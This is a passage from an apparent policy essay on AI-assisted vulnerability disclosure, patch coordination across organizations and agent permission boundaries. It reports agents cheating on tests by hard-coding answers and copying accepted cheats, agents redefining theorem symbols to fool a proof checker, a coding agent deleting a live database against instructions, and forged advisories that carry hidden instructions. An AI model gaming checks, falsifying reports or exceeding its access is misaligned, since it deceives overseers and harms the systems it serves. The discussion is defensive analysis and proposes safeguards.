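Gold Eagle divides the work in a similar way. Paul Ruggiero of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which includes CERT/CC, told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyze and rank reports. CERT/CC would then receive the reports for possible coordinated disclosure. A senior official described a team of industry and government engineers who triage, rank and fix the flaws.

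In both schemes, AI therefore does much of the reading, sorting and drafting, while people deal with maintainers and take responsibility for what goes out. This division is sensible because people can undo a wrongly merged duplicate but not a leak. Using AI does add to the risk calculated above if a clearinghouse sends embargoed reports to a model on another company's servers, because that company could also leak them.

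These bodies pass on information and schedule releases, but they do not install anything on a hospital's machines. The next section covers coordinators with the power to change systems.

There is little evidence yet of how well they work. By the start of September, Akrites had received thousands of reports, and Robinson estimated that 30% were duplicates. It was still testing its platform, which is also based on VINCE, and expected to start taking automated reports that month. Robinson said the system could handle tens of thousands of reports and produce dozens or even hundreds of patches a day. At a hundred a day, Akrites would take about a week to produce 629 patches, the number from Anthropic's campaign that maintainers had released upstream by November. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because Robinson was describing patches produced rather than released.

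Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which had not joined any of these projects, told Poireault that starting and promoting such a project is much easier than carrying out disclosure at scale. Garrity wants public evidence of completed disclosures. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline for Gold Eagle because otherwise nobody could tell whether it helped. The most useful figures would be how long each flaw spends under embargo, how many flaws leak, and how many owners have the patch a week after release.

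### Whether secrecy is still worth keeping

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for Google's Go programming language, doubts that embargoes still do much good. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) writes that maintainers used to owe finders a quick response and public credit in return for a rare insight, kept confidential. Valsorda argues that language models are now as good as almost any security researcher, and that maintainers and attackers can both run them. The insight is therefore no longer rare, and an attacker can use a model to find a flaw instead of waiting for the announcement. The scarce resource is now the work of deciding which findings are real.

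Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, made a similar point about Akrites in a post on social.kernel.org. He suggested that flaws found by language models are not really secret, so keeping them confidential might only delay the fixes.

If they are right, the earlier comparison changes, because a leak does little harm when attackers already have the flaw. Telling one more party then adds almost no risk, so the hospital should hear about the flaw at once. A long embargo would mostly keep defenders from learning about it.

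Some people who replied to Corbet qualified the argument. One said that after the easy flaws are gone, a strong model is not enough, and somebody who knows the project has to guide it. Another wanted flaws kept secret long enough for maintainers to look for similar mistakes before attackers do. Valsorda accepted that some reports remain special, particularly those about extremely severe flaws or from highly trusted sources. Valsorda also admitted that not everyone could yet run the best models, but expected open ones to catch up in one to three months. If that estimate is right, a 90-day embargo on a flaw found with a restricted model would last about as long as the restriction is useful, though secrecy would be worth more if open models took longer to catch up.

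The duplicate reports at Akrites give a rough idea of how often different people find the same flaw. If 30 of every 100 reports repeat an earlier one, the 100 reports cover 70 distinct flaws. At most 30 of those 70 (43%) have more than one reporter, so at least 57% have only one. Attackers, who don't file reports, may know about some of the flaws with only one reporter, but the overlap is still far from complete, even among people using similar tools.

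Valsorda's own point about triage is also a reason to protect a clearinghouse's files. An attacker using a model gets a long list of possible flaws and must work out which are real. A clearinghouse has already done that work, and its files may include a tested exploit for each flaw. Stealing them would save the attacker the step that Valsorda considers hardest. So secrecy could matter more after experts have checked and ranked a report than while it is still raw, since many people can generate raw reports.

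This suggests that embargoes should vary by flaw. A maintainer could fix a shallow flaw in public as soon as several people have reported it, since attackers have probably found it too. William Woodruff, who handles well over a dozen reports a week, told Valsorda that the volume had already greatly reduced the use of coordinated disclosure. A severe flaw that only one skilled team has found deserves a strict embargo with few members. An AI system with access to many reports could help tell these cases apart by tracking how often people independently report each flaw.

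### Objections to the clearinghouses

A central store of unpatched flaws is an obvious target. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers would not need to hack more than a thousand separate projects and companies if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". Akrites replies that flaws also leak without a central store, because when dozens of companies scan the same library, they all hold details of the same flaw and none of them knows how carefully the others store it. Akrites has promised to put confidentiality first, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (2026), it brought in experts from its members to attack and audit the platform before opening it.

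That reply works only if the clearinghouse reduces the number of other copies. A finder who reports a flaw to a clearinghouse still has a copy of the details, and so does the maintainer. But a clearinghouse can limit what a thief would find by storing each flaw only briefly. If 100 new flaws arrive each day and each stays for 14 days, the store holds about 1,400 at a time, compared with 9,000 if each stays for 90 days. The clearinghouse could also delete the exploit once the maintainer has tested the patch, and give analysts access only to their assigned cases.

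A shortage of analysts would therefore make the store more dangerous as well as slower to process. Moussouris said CERT/CC lacked the funding for enough analysts to run a program of Gold Eagle's size. Without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. Concern grew in October, when DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee CISA's tracking of software flaws, was leaving. That month, Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an information-sharing group for companies, said CISA had issued fewer alerts over the past year. He blamed lower federal staffing and funding.

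Defenders of the schemes expect automation to make up the shortfall. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, considers worries about validation "a bit outdated" because organizations using models like Claude Mythos have become much better at separating real flaws from false ones. The high confirmation rate in Anthropic's campaign supports this, but nobody had yet reported thousands of the flaws that the campaign confirmed. Akrites also draws labor from its members, each of which must contribute one to ten engineers. With about 20 founding members, that makes roughly 20 to 200 people.

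A clearinghouse cannot bind people who never joined it. Moussouris pointed out that researchers around the world will continue to scan whatever they like and report directly to maintainers. Any of them can end an embargo by publishing early, as happened with Log4Shell. Moussouris thought it more realistic for Gold Eagle to stop federal agencies from duplicating one another's scans. Lorenc does not expect Gold Eagle to be the first place where people report a flaw either, but sees a use for it when a flaw needs national coordination. On this view, a clearinghouse needs to receive only the few hundred flaws that affect many organizations at once, and to be ready for any of them to become public before the planned date.

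Several bodies doing similar work could create the duplication they were meant to remove. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the case for a separate federal clearinghouse was unclear, because the government could have given more resources to existing schemes. Even OSERA's founders warn, in the Linux Foundation's *FINOS Announces Intent to Form OSERA*, that separate efforts risk fragmentation, dependence on particular vendors and too much reliance on a few providers.

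People inside the projects mostly see them as complementary. In reply to a similar worry about Akrites and the distros list, Coopersmith said that the list is involved only after a project has a fix. Perron agreed and said that Akrites wanted to use existing disclosure processes. Lorenc imagines a flowchart showing whom to tell about each flaw and in what order.

Such a flowchart would be useful, but every extra stop on it adds people who know about the flaw before it is patched. A flaw might go from a bank to Athena, then to Akrites, then to the maintainer, with a copy to VINCE. The bodies would also have to agree on one publication date, because the first to publish ends the embargo for all of them. Akrites follows the upstream project's policy, which is a good rule for choosing the date because every body that handles the flaw has to deal with that project anyway.

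Membership may also be unfair to outsiders. Akrites' members pay fees, help decide which reports come first, and lend engineers who will see unpatched flaws in software that their employers run. OSERA first released some of its pilot fixes through a repository that only members could use. A small non-member hospital that uses the same code would get them later, if at all. This could leave it worse off than if nobody had a fix, because any member could find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions.

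The defense of early access is that engineers must see a flaw to fix it, and a small group is less likely to leak it than a large one. Akrites also promises to send its fixes back to the original projects, where everyone can get them. These reasons justify giving the engineers access, but not letting their employers patch first. Akrites could require borrowed engineers not to tell their employers about a flaw until the fix is released. It would have to trust them to comply, although it would be easy to notice afterwards if an employer had updated thousands of machines just before a release.

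Some maintainers also worry about losing control of their projects. The developer Eli Schwartz had heard that Akrites would declare itself "maintainer of last resort" for projects that didn't fix their software fast enough. Wheeler (2026) replied on the same mailing list with a reference to the official announcement, where the Linux Foundation limits this role to critical packages with no active maintainer and promises that fixes will otherwise go in on the maintainers' terms. This leaves room for dispute about who counts as active. A volunteer who answers mail once a month is active by some standards, but would be far too slow for a flaw that attackers are using. Because Akrites prepares a patch first, the maintainer may also be one of the last people involved to hear of the flaw, although Perron wrote that the team would try to involve maintainers early.

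### What US law protects

Companies may hesitate to share a flaw because a customer might sue over the disclosure, a regulator might use it against them, or an antitrust authority might object to competitors working together. In the United States, the main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is separate from the agency also called CISA.

The Act protects companies from liability when they share "cyber threat indicators" or "defensive measures" with the federal government or with each other. Defensive measures include remedies for a flaw. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists three other protections: an exemption from antitrust law for cooperation on cybersecurity, confidentiality for what companies share, and protection from regulatory enforcement. Two banks whose agents exchange a warning about the same faulty library could benefit from all of these protections.

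It is less certain that the Act covers everything a clearinghouse does. Wiley advises unsure companies to consult a lawyer and look for protection in the particular scheme's terms. Companies that report to a private body such as Akrites may have to rely on a contract for confidentiality. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said there was little detail about what protection companies would get for reporting voluntarily, and that they might be especially reluctant to report a flaw that had no fix yet. Those are the flaws a clearinghouse most needs to hear about early. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but would like Congress to update them.

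The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap funding bill extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). It had already expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has renewed it only for short periods since then, and it has lapsed more than once. A long renewal has support in both parties. But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it, demanding an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). In November, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035 as part of the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

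A senior White House official said in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law were not renewed. Daniel told Roll Call that the uncertainty had not changed much about how companies share information so far, though it may have discouraged new organizations from starting.

Automated sharing would make a lapse harder to handle. A company's lawyers can tell its staff to stop sending reports on the day the protections end, but an AI agent would keep exchanging findings unless someone had built in a check that the law was still in force. During the 2025 lapse, Senator Gary Peters introduced a bill that would have protected companies retroactively, but it has not become law.

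## One central coordinator or many separate agents

Once a patch is public, somebody still has to install it on machines in thousands of organizations. AI agents could do that work in three ways. A *central agent* would have access to every organization's systems and make the changes itself. A *central adviser* would send out facts and suggestions, and each organization's own agent would decide what to do with them. In a *peer network*, the organizations' agents would coordinate directly with each other.

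No published experiment compares the three on a real patch, so this section compares them using an invented case and then experiments on parts of the problem.

### One patch, 1,000 organizations

Suppose the maintainers of a library for unpacking compressed files release an urgent patch at noon on a Monday. Of 1,000 organizations, 600 run the library. One of them, a hospital, refuses to patch before Thursday because the update requires restarting its scanner, which is fully booked until then.

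A central agent already has everyone's inventory, so it can pick out the 600 within minutes. It sets the order of work and can ensure that two hospitals that cover for each other don't restart on the same night. Organizations don't have to message each other. But anyone who steals the agent's credentials, or misleads it, can get into all 1,000. The hospital's refusal counts only if the hospital can enforce it, for instance by withdrawing the agent's login, and then the agent can't look after the hospital's other machines either.

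The hosting companies that patched in bulk after Heartbleed in 2014 did something close to this. They already ran the servers, so they didn't need to ask thousands of customers for access.

A central adviser sends the same advisory to all 1,000 agents. Each one searches its own inventory and replies, for a total of 2,000 messages if all of them answer. The hospital's agent replies that it will install the patch on Thursday and is blocking archives from outside until then. The adviser can suggest a better stopgap but can't overrule the hospital, and the other 999 agents continue their work in the meantime. The adviser knows only what the agents report, so if 80 don't reply, it can't tell whether they don't have the library or have stopped working.

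The US rules for federal agencies and the clearinghouses already divide the work roughly this way, mostly with people in the local role. *AgenticVM* (2026) describes a similarly limited prototype that works inside a single organization. Its AI recommends repairs, and a person must approve anything that could affect live systems.

In a peer network, 1,000 agents could form 499,500 pairs, so each would deal regularly with only a few others. If each has six contacts, news from one agent needs at least five steps to reach everyone, and more where contacts overlap. This delay hardly matters for a public patch, because every agent can read the maintainers' announcement. Direct contact is more useful for details that concern only a few parties. For example, the hospital's agent can ask the scanner manufacturer's agent when its update will be ready, or agree with a neighboring hospital's agent on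 who restarts first.

When the hospital refuses, its contacts can protect themselves, perhaps by not accepting its files until Thursday. But nobody knows how many of the 600 are still exposed. Local agreements that are each sensible can also produce a bad result together. If hospital A agrees with B to restart on Tuesday, and C agrees the same with D, the region's only two burns units, at A and C, will restart on the same day.

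| | Central agent | Central adviser | Peer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows what | the center sees every system | the center knows the flaw and whatever members report | each agent knows its own systems and its contacts' answers |
| Who decides | the center | each organization | each organization, by agreement with partners |
| Messages | commands to each system | about 2,000 | depends on who has to agree with whom |
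| One member refuses | it must block the center's access | the center records the reason and the date | partners adjust, but others may never hear |
| Worst single failure | one stolen login opens 1,000 organizations | one wrong advisory reaches 1,000 agents | nobody notices a gap or a clash |

For most organizations the adviser looks like the best default, because a refusal does little damage and someone can still count the exposed organizations. Partners whose systems depend on each other could add direct dealing. A small organization with no staff to supervise an agent may be better off with a company that patches for it, as the hosting companies' customers were in 2014.

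### What the agents would send each other

Agents from different suppliers must all interpret messages the same way. Four formats cover most of what they would have to exchange.

| Format | What an agent can read from it | What it still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Software bill of materials (SBOM) | the components in a product, with their versions | whether the list is complete |
| CSAF advisory | which versions have the flaw, which fix it, and what else helps | whether to act now, and what might break |
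| VEX statement | whether a given product is affected and, if not, why | whether the author is right about this installation |
| CACAO playbook | the steps of a response, in order | whether the steps suit this organization and who may approve them |

During Log4Shell, defenders lacked software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the components in each product. CISA's current guidance, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), asks for every component, including the components of components. If something is missing, the SBOM's author should state whether it is unknown or withheld. A recipient should then be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect a product if the faulty component isn't on its list, but this is safe only if the list is accurate. A digital signature confirms who made the list and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is accurate.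 To check accuracy, CISA suggests tools that examine the finished program for unlisted components.

The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a format for vendors' security notices. Version 2.0 became an international standard in May 2025, according to the standards body OASIS (2025). A draft of the next version, OASIS's *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (2026), has fields for fixed versions, workarounds and whether a restart is required. That is most of what the hospital needs to book its change window. For flaws under embargo, a notice can also include a planned disclosure date and an identifier for the closed group that may read it. The draft recommends a new group identifier for each case, since the participants usually differ.

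Two details in the draft could cause a simple agent to make mistakes. Readers may assume that an official fix fully removes the flaw unless the advisory notes otherwise, but many first fixes are incomplete. A vendor may also recommend a version that still has the flaw if the fixed version introduced something worse. In that case, an agent that always installed the newest "fixed" version would go against the vendor's advice.

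A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement answers a narrower question, and can be carried in a CSAF document. An invented example for the hospital's scanner might contain:

```
product:        Scanner S4, firmware 7.2
vulnerability:  (CVE number of the library flaw)
status:         not_affected
justification:  vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path
```

The scanner contains the faulty code but never runs it. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) allows four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed and under investigation. "Not affected" needs one of five standard reasons or a written explanation. There is no default status, so an agent that finds no statement about a product can't tell whether the product is affected. This will happen often because, according to CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023), issuing VEX is a business decision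 for most suppliers. A statement's author must be a person or an organization, even if a tool generated the text, so somebody is always answerable for it.

Deciding whether a product is affected is hard even for experts. For *VEX-Bench*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) collected 75 real cases in which a project used a component with a known flaw. Specialists spent about half an hour on each. On 15 trial cases that five of them labeled separately, their agreement score was 0.667, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The specialists judged 22 of the 75 projects to be affected.

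The researchers then gave AI agents the same task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was right in 89% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 88%, for roughly a dollar or less per case. Always answering "not affected" would have been right in 71% of cases, so the misses are more informative than the overall accuracy. Claude missed 12% of the affected projects and GPT-5.5 missed 27%, though these rates are imprecise because there were only 22 affected cases. At these rates, if 300 manufacturers with affected products relied on Claude, about 36 would wrongly tell customers that their products were not affected. With GPT-5.5, about 82 would. Newer models probably miss fewer.

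CACAO playbooks come closest to instructions for an agent, because each sets out steps for detecting, limiting or repairing a problem in a form that software can run. OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0* warns that most shared playbooks will need changes before they work in the recipient's environment, and that the people and systems there may have different permissions from those the author assumed. For example, a playbook that begins by restarting the server would be dangerous in an intensive care unit, even though it is fine for a photo blog. Only a playbook's creator may issue a new version under the same identifier, and anyone else who changes it must publish it as a new playbook. This makes it easier to see whose steps an agent is following.

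### When one agent serves rivals

Suppose two competing banks hire the same company's agent, and both need an engineer's help to install an urgent patch. The company has one engineer free. It could help the bank that pays more, the one that asked first, or the one with more customers at risk. Any of these choices might be defensible, but the banks should know the rule before the emergency, and an outsider should be able to check afterwards whether the company followed it.

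The conflict between organizations is sharpest for a central agent that both decides the order of repairs and carries them out. A coordinator that only advises can notify everyone at once and has to ration only scarce help. In a peer network, each agent can serve a single principal, but the conflict then affects what the agents tell each other. For example, a hospital's agent may hide that a machine is unpatched if its partners would respond by cutting the hospital off.

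The agent can also leak information when it tries to help. If it warns one bank that the patch broke a certain loan program "at another client", that bank may be able to guess which rival uses the program. Totals can reveal as much. If the agent has only two banking clients and reports that one of them has patched, the bank that patched knows its competitor is exposed.

The company could run a separate copy of the agent for each client, with no shared memory, and publish totals only for large groups. But much of the benefit of a common agent comes from shared experience. If a patch breaks the loan program at one bank, another bank needs to know before installing it. A reasonable compromise is to share the product, version and fault, but not the client or the time, although this would do little to hide the client's identity in an industry with only three members.

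Suppliers also have conflicts of interest. A manufacturer that declares its scanner "not affected" avoids the cost of an update and difficult questions from hospitals. VEX lets third parties write statements too, so a hospital's agent could look for a second opinion when the supplier's answer suits the supplier.

### The same mistake everywhere

Adding a second agent to check the first helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose one agent misses 12% of affected products and another misses 27%, as in the VEX-Bench results. If their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss about 3%. If the second agent missed everything the first did, together they would still miss 12%, and the second check would create false confidence without catching anything more.

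Checks that look separate often share a source. *Vexed by VEX Tools* (Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid, 2025) compared seven tools that generate VEX reports by running them on the same 48 containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. The tools reported between 191 and 18,680 vulnerabilities. The two most similar tools shared 69% of their combined findings, and most pairs shared far less.

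The best predictor of agreement between two scanners was whether they used the same vulnerability databases, with a correlation of 88%. So when two scanners agree, they may just be repeating the same database entry, including its errors. The study measured consistency, not accuracy, so it can't show which scanner was right.

One error can spread widely in all three arrangements. A central agent's mistakes affect every organization it coordinates, and an adviser's error reaches every agent that trusts it. In a peer network, even a thousand separately owned agents don't make independent judgments if they all run the same model and read the same database. An organization that wants real variety has to check which models and databases its own agent and its partners' agents use.

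### False advisories

An attacker who can't break into 1,000 organizations might try to send their agents a forged advisory. The advisory could point to a malicious "fix" or report that a vulnerable product is safe. It could also hide instructions in the free-text description that CSAF requires for each remedy, and a language model that reads this text might follow them.

Agents should refuse to act on unsigned advisories, because signatures stop simple forgeries. But signatures don't help if an attacker has stolen the signing key or if an honest author is wrong. The early claims of successful PHP attacks, for example, were later retracted. Agents that had passed on those claims would also have had to pass on the retractions, and in a peer network nobody can be sure that a retraction reached everyone.

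An agent can ask for more evidence when wrong advice would do more harm. An advisory that falsely lists a product as affected does little harm. If it falsely lists the product as unaffected, the machine stays vulnerable and nobody checks it again. A false notice that leads an agent to install new code could give an attacker control of the machine. A hospital could let its agent accept a notice that a product is affected from any known sender, require a second source for a notice that it is unaffected, and install code only from the manufacturer's usual update channel.

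### How cheating spread among agents

An agent can also pick up bad habits from other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this on 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Its 17 experiments were preregistered, meaning the design and predictions were fixed in advance.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by writing the expected answer into its program.

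Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check had labeled accepted or rejected. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Experiments with planted cheats confirmed that the example itself caused the increase. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%.

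Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid cautions that the models' ranking may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. The rejected entries still contained a method that passed the test.

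Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest unlabeled code from six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, while 64 planted agents submitted honest work. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings, the share ended at 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

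The gap between 44% and 2% overstates the effect of one neighbor, because the experimenter controlled only the planted cheater's position. Agents that found a problem easy to cheat on may have been clustered in the same networks. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

Cheats have also spread without a researcher planting one. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that the statement became trivially true and the checker accepted the proof. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent proofs while looking for good techniques.

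The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is more cautious about another case, in which agents shared exploits on a message board. Agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged their cheating more than it caused it.

### From cheating on tests to false patch reports

A patching agent could have much the same incentive to cheat. Suppose the adviser marks a hospital as finished once its agent reports the fixed version number for every device. If the hospital has a printer for which no update exists, the agent can pass that check only dishonestly, for example by changing the version label. If agents also share their methods in a common record, the next agent with the same kind of printer will find the trick there, marked as accepted.

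The finding shows that an agent's good record when tested alone is weak evidence of how it will behave once it can read what other agents got away with. It applies most directly to machines that nobody can fix before the deadline, because Vaid's agents had no honest way to pass. On an ordinary server, installing the patch is usually as easy as faking it. The tasks were also all programming problems, and agents in different organizations wouldn't normally see each other's work, so 94% is not an estimate of how many patch reports would be false.

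A peer network whose agents swap methods looks most like the 256-agent experiment. Copies of a central agent that share a memory would have a similar problem. An adviser is in a better position to avoid this problem, because it can check a method before passing it on.

The easiest safeguard is to accept "can't patch" as an answer, with a reason and a stopgap, so that an agent doesn't have to choose between lying and failing. The wording of the instructions also matters. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told this.

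Somebody other than the patching agent should then test whether the flaw is still there. Researchers tested for Heartbleed with harmless requests that would have worked even if the version label was false. Vaid likewise recommends that a system accept work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. For machines that outsiders can't reach, a separate program with read-only access could compare the code running in memory with the fingerprint of the patched version. Conventional software should do this job because it won't pick up habits from a shared record.

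The checker doesn't have to visit every organization. If 10% of 1,000 organizations had filed false reports, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. At 2% the chance falls to about 64%, so a small sample can reliably detect widespread false reporting but often misses a few isolated cases.

The timing of a warning also matters. In another of Vaid's experiments, an honest agent warned its team about a cheat. If the shared record hadn't yet labeled the cheat, 20% of agents went on to cheat, but if the record already listed it as accepted, 82% did. New methods should therefore stay out of the record until someone has checked them. Vaid hasn't tested whether deleting a cheat from the record afterwards would undo the damage.

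These checks would catch a false report, but they could still pass a patch that stops the known attack and leaves another way in. They also require access that owners may not want to give. A program that can read the memory of a hospital's servers, for example, can also read patients' records.

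## What an agent may do inside an organization

Before an agent can check or patch a hospital's servers, the hospital has to decide what to let it do there. People often ask only whether the agent "has permission", but that phrase covers four separate things:

- **Ability** is what the agent could do if nothing stood in its way.
- **Access** is what its credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, let it do.
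- **Approval** is what its principal has agreed that it should do.
- **Authority** is what the principal has the right to approve.

### A flaw in a scanner under contract

Suppose a hospital's IT director has authorized an agent to install an urgent patch on 38 servers. While searching the network, the agent finds the same flaw in a scanner. The hospital owns the scanner, but under the service contract only the manufacturer's engineers may change its software. The agent can still log in because the scanner has the same password as the servers.

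| Action | Ability | Access | Approval | Hospital's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch one of the 38 servers | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Patch the payroll server, which isn't one of the 38 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Block outside archives at the hospital's firewall | yes | no | no | yes |
| Patch the scanner | probably | yes | no | no |

The agent's next step depends on which permission is missing. For the payroll server, it can ask the director. For the firewall, it needs the director's approval and a new credential. For the scanner, the director's approval would not be enough, because that approval doesn't change the contract. Even if the agent asked first, a busy director who had forgotten the contract might say yes, and the agent would install a patch that nobody had tested on that scanner. The agent should report the flaw to the manufacturer and propose the firewall rule, which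 protects the scanner without altering it.

The director's authority also has limits inside the hospital. The director may be allowed to restart a server at night but not to close the radiology department for an afternoon.

Software can test access by trying to log in, and it can look up approval in a stored record. Authority is harder to check because it depends on contracts, licenses and job descriptions that few inventories include. The hospital could add an inventory field that names who may approve changes to each machine, and instruct the agent to make no changes to a machine if the field is blank. An agent could draft these entries from the contracts, but someone who understands the contracts should confirm the entries. A later section discusses whether anyone may repair a system whose owner never agreed.

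An agent's access can exceed what it has been approved to do. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The agent's credentials allowed the deletion, so the instruction was the only barrier. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, which reduced the agent's access instead of relying on clearer instructions.

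### Building the boundary

For the 38 servers, the record that sets the agent's permission boundary might look like this:

```
agent:      hospital-patch-03
acts for:   the IT director; the duty engineer supervises tonight
read:       version numbers on every server
propose:    any change, to the duty engineer
install:    the maintainers' signed update, on the 38 listed servers
approve:    nothing
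time:       Monday 22:00 to Tuesday 04:00
limits:     4 servers at once, 38 in total, $200 of computing
log:        on a separate machine; the agent can only add entries
stop:       the duty engineer, or 2 failed restarts
```

The agent gets its own identity instead of using an engineer's account. The log then shows which actions were the agent's and which were the engineer's, and the hospital can block the agent without locking out a person. Czarniak also wants every agent's identity to be traceable to a human controller, so that someone is accountable for the agent.

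The agent's credentials should expire quickly and work only for the current job. For agents that write code, Czarniak recommends short-lived tokens that work only in the part of the code under review. The hospital's equivalent would be a token for one server and one update. A thief could use a 15-minute token for far less time than a 90-day password, but an automated attacker can do a great deal in 15 minutes, so narrow scope probably matters more than short life. The service that issues the tokens also has to check the record each time it issues one, or the agent could keep renewing them after its window had closed.

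Reading, proposing, installing and approving should be separate rights. Even the right to read needs limits, because hospital systems hold patients' records. Czarniak advises keeping health data away from agents altogether and testing the agents on made-up data. The agent needs only version numbers to find the flaw. The right to propose can be much broader and should include changes the agent may not make itself. Otherwise, the hospital might never learn about a flaw in the scanner.

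Neither an agent nor another copy of the same model should approve the agent's proposals. Czarniak would limit a centralized coding agent to proposing changes, which then go through automated tests and a human engineer's review. In the hospital, the agent could likewise choose which server to update next while conventional software installs the update, as long as both the server and the update are in the record.

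The time window keeps restarts out of clinic hours and makes any activity at noon suspicious. The limits on money and repetition reduce how much a stuck agent can waste. Czarniak warns that an agent trying to prove a flaw can use up its budget in a loop of writing a script, failing and rewriting it. Limits should apply to the night's total as well as to each request, because an agent could otherwise split a large change into many small ones.

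The log should record the model version, the test results and the person who approved the change, as Czarniak recommends for AI-written patches. If the agent can only add entries, it can't erase the record of a mistake, but it could still add a false entry. The servers should therefore send their own records of logins and installations to the same place.

The stop control must work even if the agent ignores it. The duty engineer should be able to cancel the agent's credentials, after which no server will accept its commands. Cutting the agent off during an installation could leave a server half updated, so the normal control should block new installations and let the current one finish. The engineer also needs an emergency control that stops everything immediately.

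All of these rules have to be enforced outside the model, because attackers can hide instructions in code comments and third-party components as well as in advisories. Czarniak proposes putting conventional policy software between the agent and the systems it uses, with AI filters as a second layer. If a misled agent then tried to log in to the scanner, the policy software would block it because the scanner isn't in the record.

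### Standards for delegated authority

Organizations already have systems for managing the identities of employees and ordinary programs. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, covers the tools available for extending these systems to agents that act for somebody else, and the problems that remain. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in to online services, published the white paper in October 2025. Several of the open problems it describes would arise in the hospital.

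An agent may have to act on an approval while the person who gave it is away. For example, a director might approve a patch at five in the afternoon for the agent to install at two in the morning, and the maintainers may withdraw the patch in between. An approval should therefore expire at a fixed time, or sooner if the facts it was based on change.

An agent may also pass work to further agents, which is called recursive delegation. A sensible rule is that each agent can pass on only the rights it has. The hospital's agent could give a helper rights over ten of its 38 servers, but not over the payroll server. The log would need to show the whole chain of delegation back to the director, or nobody could tell for whom the helper was acting.

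Organizations also need to be able to trust each other's agents. When the hospital's agent asks the manufacturer for the date of the scanner update, the manufacturer needs proof that the agent acts for that hospital. The white paper also discusses agents that act for several users at once, as in the previous section's example of the two banks.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it released a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the draft covers how organizations should identify and control agents that act with little human supervision, and proposes a project to adapt existing identity systems to them. It drew more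 than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement for a November conference session on the feedback and NIST's next steps. An industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, has moved faster and published version 1.0 of its *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) in March.

A common standard for permission records would matter more for repairs across thousands of organizations than for repairs at a single hospital. If 1,000 organizations each write these records differently, a supplier's agent has to interpret 1,000 formats, and any misreading could give it too much access. But even a good standard can't show whether the person who granted a permission had the authority to grant it. If the director signs a delegation that covers the scanner, the software will accept the genuine signature even though the director had no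 right to give that approval.

### Which actions need a person

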